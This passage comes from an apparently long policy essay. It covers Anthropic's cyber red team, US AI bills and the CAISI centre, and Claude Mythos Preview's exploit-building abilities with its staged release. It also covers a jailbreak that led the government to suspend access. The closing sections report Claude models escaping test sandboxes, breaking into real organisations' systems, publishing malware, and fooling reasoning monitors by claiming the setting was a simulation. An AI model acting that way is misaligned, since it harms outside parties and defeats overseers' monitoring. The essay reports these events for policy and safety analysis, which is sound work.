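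Trahan's bill is the closest to what Graham asked for because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but it contains the blocking power he left out. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

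SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and it has just one. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

It is still reasonable to start where Graham did, because a regulator that cannot test a model well has no good basis for blocking it. If Congress did create a blocking power, it would also have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. The regulator could block a model in that case if the developer had to show that it was safe, but not if the government had to show that it was dangerous. But these are reasons to build up CAISI before using the power, not reasons for Congress to leave the power out of the law.

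### What has happened to CAISI

The centre still appears to have no permanent basis in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would provide one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). House committees cleared 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a similar provision. Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

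Meanwhile the administration has changed the centre without waiting for Congress. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though people still use the old name. The change fits President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "super intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). More seriously, the Associated Press found in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

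This matters because Graham's plan depends on a competent and trusted tester inside government. A law would make the centre harder to abolish and easier to fund, but it would not by itself make the centre independent of the White House, particularly if a cabinet member chose the director. If the centre publishes nothing, the public will again have to rely on what developers disclose.

CAISI also has competition. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on classified tests of models' hacking abilities and voluntary early access for the government. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee chairman, said the order gave the work to the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War, and did not mention Commerce. By December the White House had gone beyond voluntary access and given leading developers until the 31st to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's approval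 requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does. The voluntary agreement Graham recommended in 2025 is now one of the milder proposals under debate.

### Telling Congress before the attack

Sharing indicators helps only after somebody has attacked, and Graham told Brecheen that industry and government also needed to share information "prior to the attack occurring". He said that Anthropic regularly briefed people on what models were becoming able to do. He reasoned that better models would lead to kinds of attack that nobody in industry or government had seen before. Officials who know only about past attacks would not recognise them. He made a similar point about American allies, saying that joint testing with them had helped everyone understand "what's coming down the pipeline".

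In 2026 he did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. On 13 May, Graham and Josh Tilstra, from Anthropic's national security policy team, led a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee that included a live demonstration. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the committee had recently held another closed session with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its Democrats wanted a classified one. Ogles and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the May briefing.

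There is some evidence that early warnings change minds. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had motivated her to support a federal AI bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state AI laws.

The difficulty is that a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. A committee aide left the May briefing convinced that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. Another attendee said members had asked whether the government was using Mythos, and about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military uses of Claude. These are sensible questions for a committee to ask, but Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake in them.

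Critics had made this objection before the espionage report appeared. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, who said that companies that build their strategy around safety and openness gain credibility with regulators and help write the rules, which affects who gets the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought the team's place in the policy department probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. She said it also showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Huang accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt competitors, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie". Huang also has an interest, since his company sells the chips that Anthropic wants to keep out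 of China.

Graham replied that "it's really important for the public to know about this". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran the policy department, said he had put the team there so that its evidence would guide public debate as well as company decisions. He expected the team's work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", but said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

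Clark's answer is candid, and a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic also disclosed in the espionage report that Chinese hackers had used Claude, which is bad publicity. But mixed motives make outside checking more important, and Clark slightly weakened his case on that point. He said he trusted the team's hacking tests because they had never been published, so no model could have seen the answers in advance. That secrecy makes the scores more reliable for Anthropic, but it also prevents most other people from verifying them. METR's access to the company since October 2026 is a better response to this problem than further assurances from the team.

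Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed a harder test of Anthropic's sincerity, asking whether it would put its business second when its own policy team raised a legitimate national-security concern. The requests of December 2025 are little evidence either way, because they would have required very little sacrifice from the company. Anthropic already let CAISI test its models, published its results, shared intelligence and supplied defenders, and chip controls would mainly hold back its Chinese competitors. A request for the power to block Claude's release would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity.

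## Claude Mythos and the decision to give defenders access first

Graham's team had watched models fail most basic hacking tasks in 2023, do them reliably in 2024, and beat people in some contests in 2025. Anthropic had quietly entered Claude in competitions designed for humans, where it often finished in the top quarter but trailed the strongest teams on the hardest problems.

Finding a flaw in software (a vulnerability) is a separate skill from developing a working way to attack it (an exploit). In March 2026 Anthropic still considered Claude Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was also good at exploiting them.

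*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which lists Graham as an author, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. One test used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, the team ran each model on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the resulting crashes on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

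Mythos Preview did so well on the older tests that they could no longer measure its ability, and a good score on a known flaw might only mean that the answer was in its training data. So the team had it look for "zero-days", which are previously unknown flaws. It found them in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The thousand runs that found that flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

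Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so another developer could produce a similar model unintentionally and might not notice unless it tested for the skill.

Outside testers broadly agreed about the jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. AISI also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

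### A head start

Anthropic said it gave defenders access first because it expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of them might release theirs carelessly. Carlini and colleagues thought defenders would gain more than attackers in the long run, as they had from earlier automatic bug-finding tools, but feared that attackers would gain more in the short run. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was a primary reason for holding it back.

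On 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and hoped eventually to release models with abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's, which it called "Mythos-class", to everyone. It was also discussing the model with US officials.

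In the Fox Business interview on 23 July, Graham said that in April his team had seen for the first time that a model could begin to attack weaknesses in someone's computer or phone, to steal money or reach private information. Defenders therefore got access before anyone else, to give them "a head start patching and fixing the systems". He praised the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for his thinking about what industry should fix first and how to distribute the fixes quickly enough. Fixes need to be installed quickly because attackers can study them to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed them. Graham called the project "a major success".

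### How much did defenders fix?

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners in the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

But open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had patched few of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance put the total at 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports.

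Some of the shortfall was due to timing, since the update came six weeks into the project, before the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had run out. Anthropic also thought it was missing patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. The team now offers maintainers an opt-in scanning service, OSS Scanner, listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

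In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", pointed out that almost nothing had been patched, and objected to taking Anthropic's word for the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Even if he was right about that, Anthropic was more worried about exploits, and Epoch AI's comparison supports Anthropic on that point.

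His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In April more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, though for only some of the thousands of findings it claimed. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can practically write a different document later that produces the same code. When Anthropic releases a document, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that it existed in April, but until then they can't judge how serious the flaw was.

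### Who had access, and for how long

Giving defenders a head start also requires keeping everyone else out. In April Anthropic investigated a report that a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since its launch, through a vendor's system. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* adds that Anthropic had found no sign of activity beyond that system. Graham took questions on television that month, in Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Logan Graham addresses Mythos investigation and the future of cybersecurity* (2026). The report showed that the security of a restricted release depends on the contractors who handle it, though it did not show that anyone had carried out an attack with the model.

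Many legitimate defenders had no access. The first group had few members from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

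Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that the restriction was hurting defenders rather than attackers. GLM-5.2 was a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download and run privately. Attackers could therefore use a nearly as capable model without being monitored, while most defenders could not use the best one. The strength of this argument depends on how far the open models were behind Mythos Preview. If they could not build exploits as Mythos Preview could, then withholding it still denied attackers an important capability.

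Within weeks of the April announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An open-weight model with the same skills would be harder to contain because, as AISI warned, its developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

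In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai copied part of Anthropic's approach by giving selected security partners access first, but it delayed publishing the weights by only two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In one set of tests reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

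Graham's team concluded that the models it had been expecting "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in criticising a free competitor, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published twelve days earlier.

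Defenders therefore had a little under five months. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If a flaw was reported much later, an attacker could have had the new model before the normal period for fixing it ended.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. That may mean defenders used their time well, but attackers can be slow to adopt new tools, and it is hard to tell which model someone has run on a private computer. Graham's verdict seems fair for large companies that could fix their own code, but the published figures support a much more modest claim for open-source software, and the interview included no newer figures.

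### Later models in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model, but on 9 June it released one for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how fast the company had moved since April. The change within a week is odder, because outside testers had already spent weeks attacking the new model's safeguards when Anthropic made its 2 June statement.

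Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests about hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

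Anthropic has kept this split. In September it released Fable 5.1 generally but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened three access tiers that security professionals could apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Staged release, which began as an emergency measure for one model, had become the company's normal way of selling its strongest models.

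### When the government stepped in

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the defenders who had just received Mythos 5.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced a demonstration exploit, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests were right, the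 jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. The government had not explained its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The company described the changes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed Anthropic's commitments in a letter and kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called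 Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

The effects extended to OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). For a few weeks, the executive branch decided who could use the most advanced American models, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

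In its statement on the order, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis. Graham had not included this power in his requests to Congress six months earlier, and the company's statement does not show that he had changed his mind.

The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed on how to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. But the companies are writing a scale that will be used to judge them, so it can't settle a dispute with the government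 unless the government agrees to it.

On 23 July, three weeks after the models returned, Graham called for shared testing standards and for publishing results before release. Glasswing shows that developers cannot reveal unpatched flaws, but they can still publish scores and methods, as his team did in April. An agreed standard would have given both sides a common measure in June, though somebody would still have had to decide what score justified a recall.

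### When the test does the damage

On the day of that interview, Anthropic began checking whether its own hacking tests had harmed anyone. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents of its own. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

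In each one, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Claude then broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one case it reached a database with several hundred rows of company data, and in another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

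Anthropic's first explanation was mostly operational. Someone had configured the environment wrongly, and Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic also reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September the company blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

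These incidents complicate Graham's advice to test early. Early tests take place when the developer knows least about the model's behaviour, and testers remove safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic believes the protections on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, so in this respect the test was more dangerous than the product. Capability evaluations also did not reveal the problem in advance, because they measure what a model can do, and the problem was how this model behaved when the exercise went wrong.

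Graham also wants wider testing, which would mean more test environments that could be set up badly. Even a careful setup is not always enough. AISI reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

None of this is a good reason to test later, since a developer that skips the test will learn about the ability from its customers or from an attacker. But it does mean containment must be ready before testing starts, just as an if-then commitment requires safeguards to be ready before release. Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it made changes, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new monitor stops a model in real time if it tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and the riskiest internal tests now run in more strongly isolated systems.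 Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to similar rules. They should cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model exactly what it may attack.

Anthropic also gave METR wide access to investigate the incidents independently. The new real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic's own checks had also found that another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.
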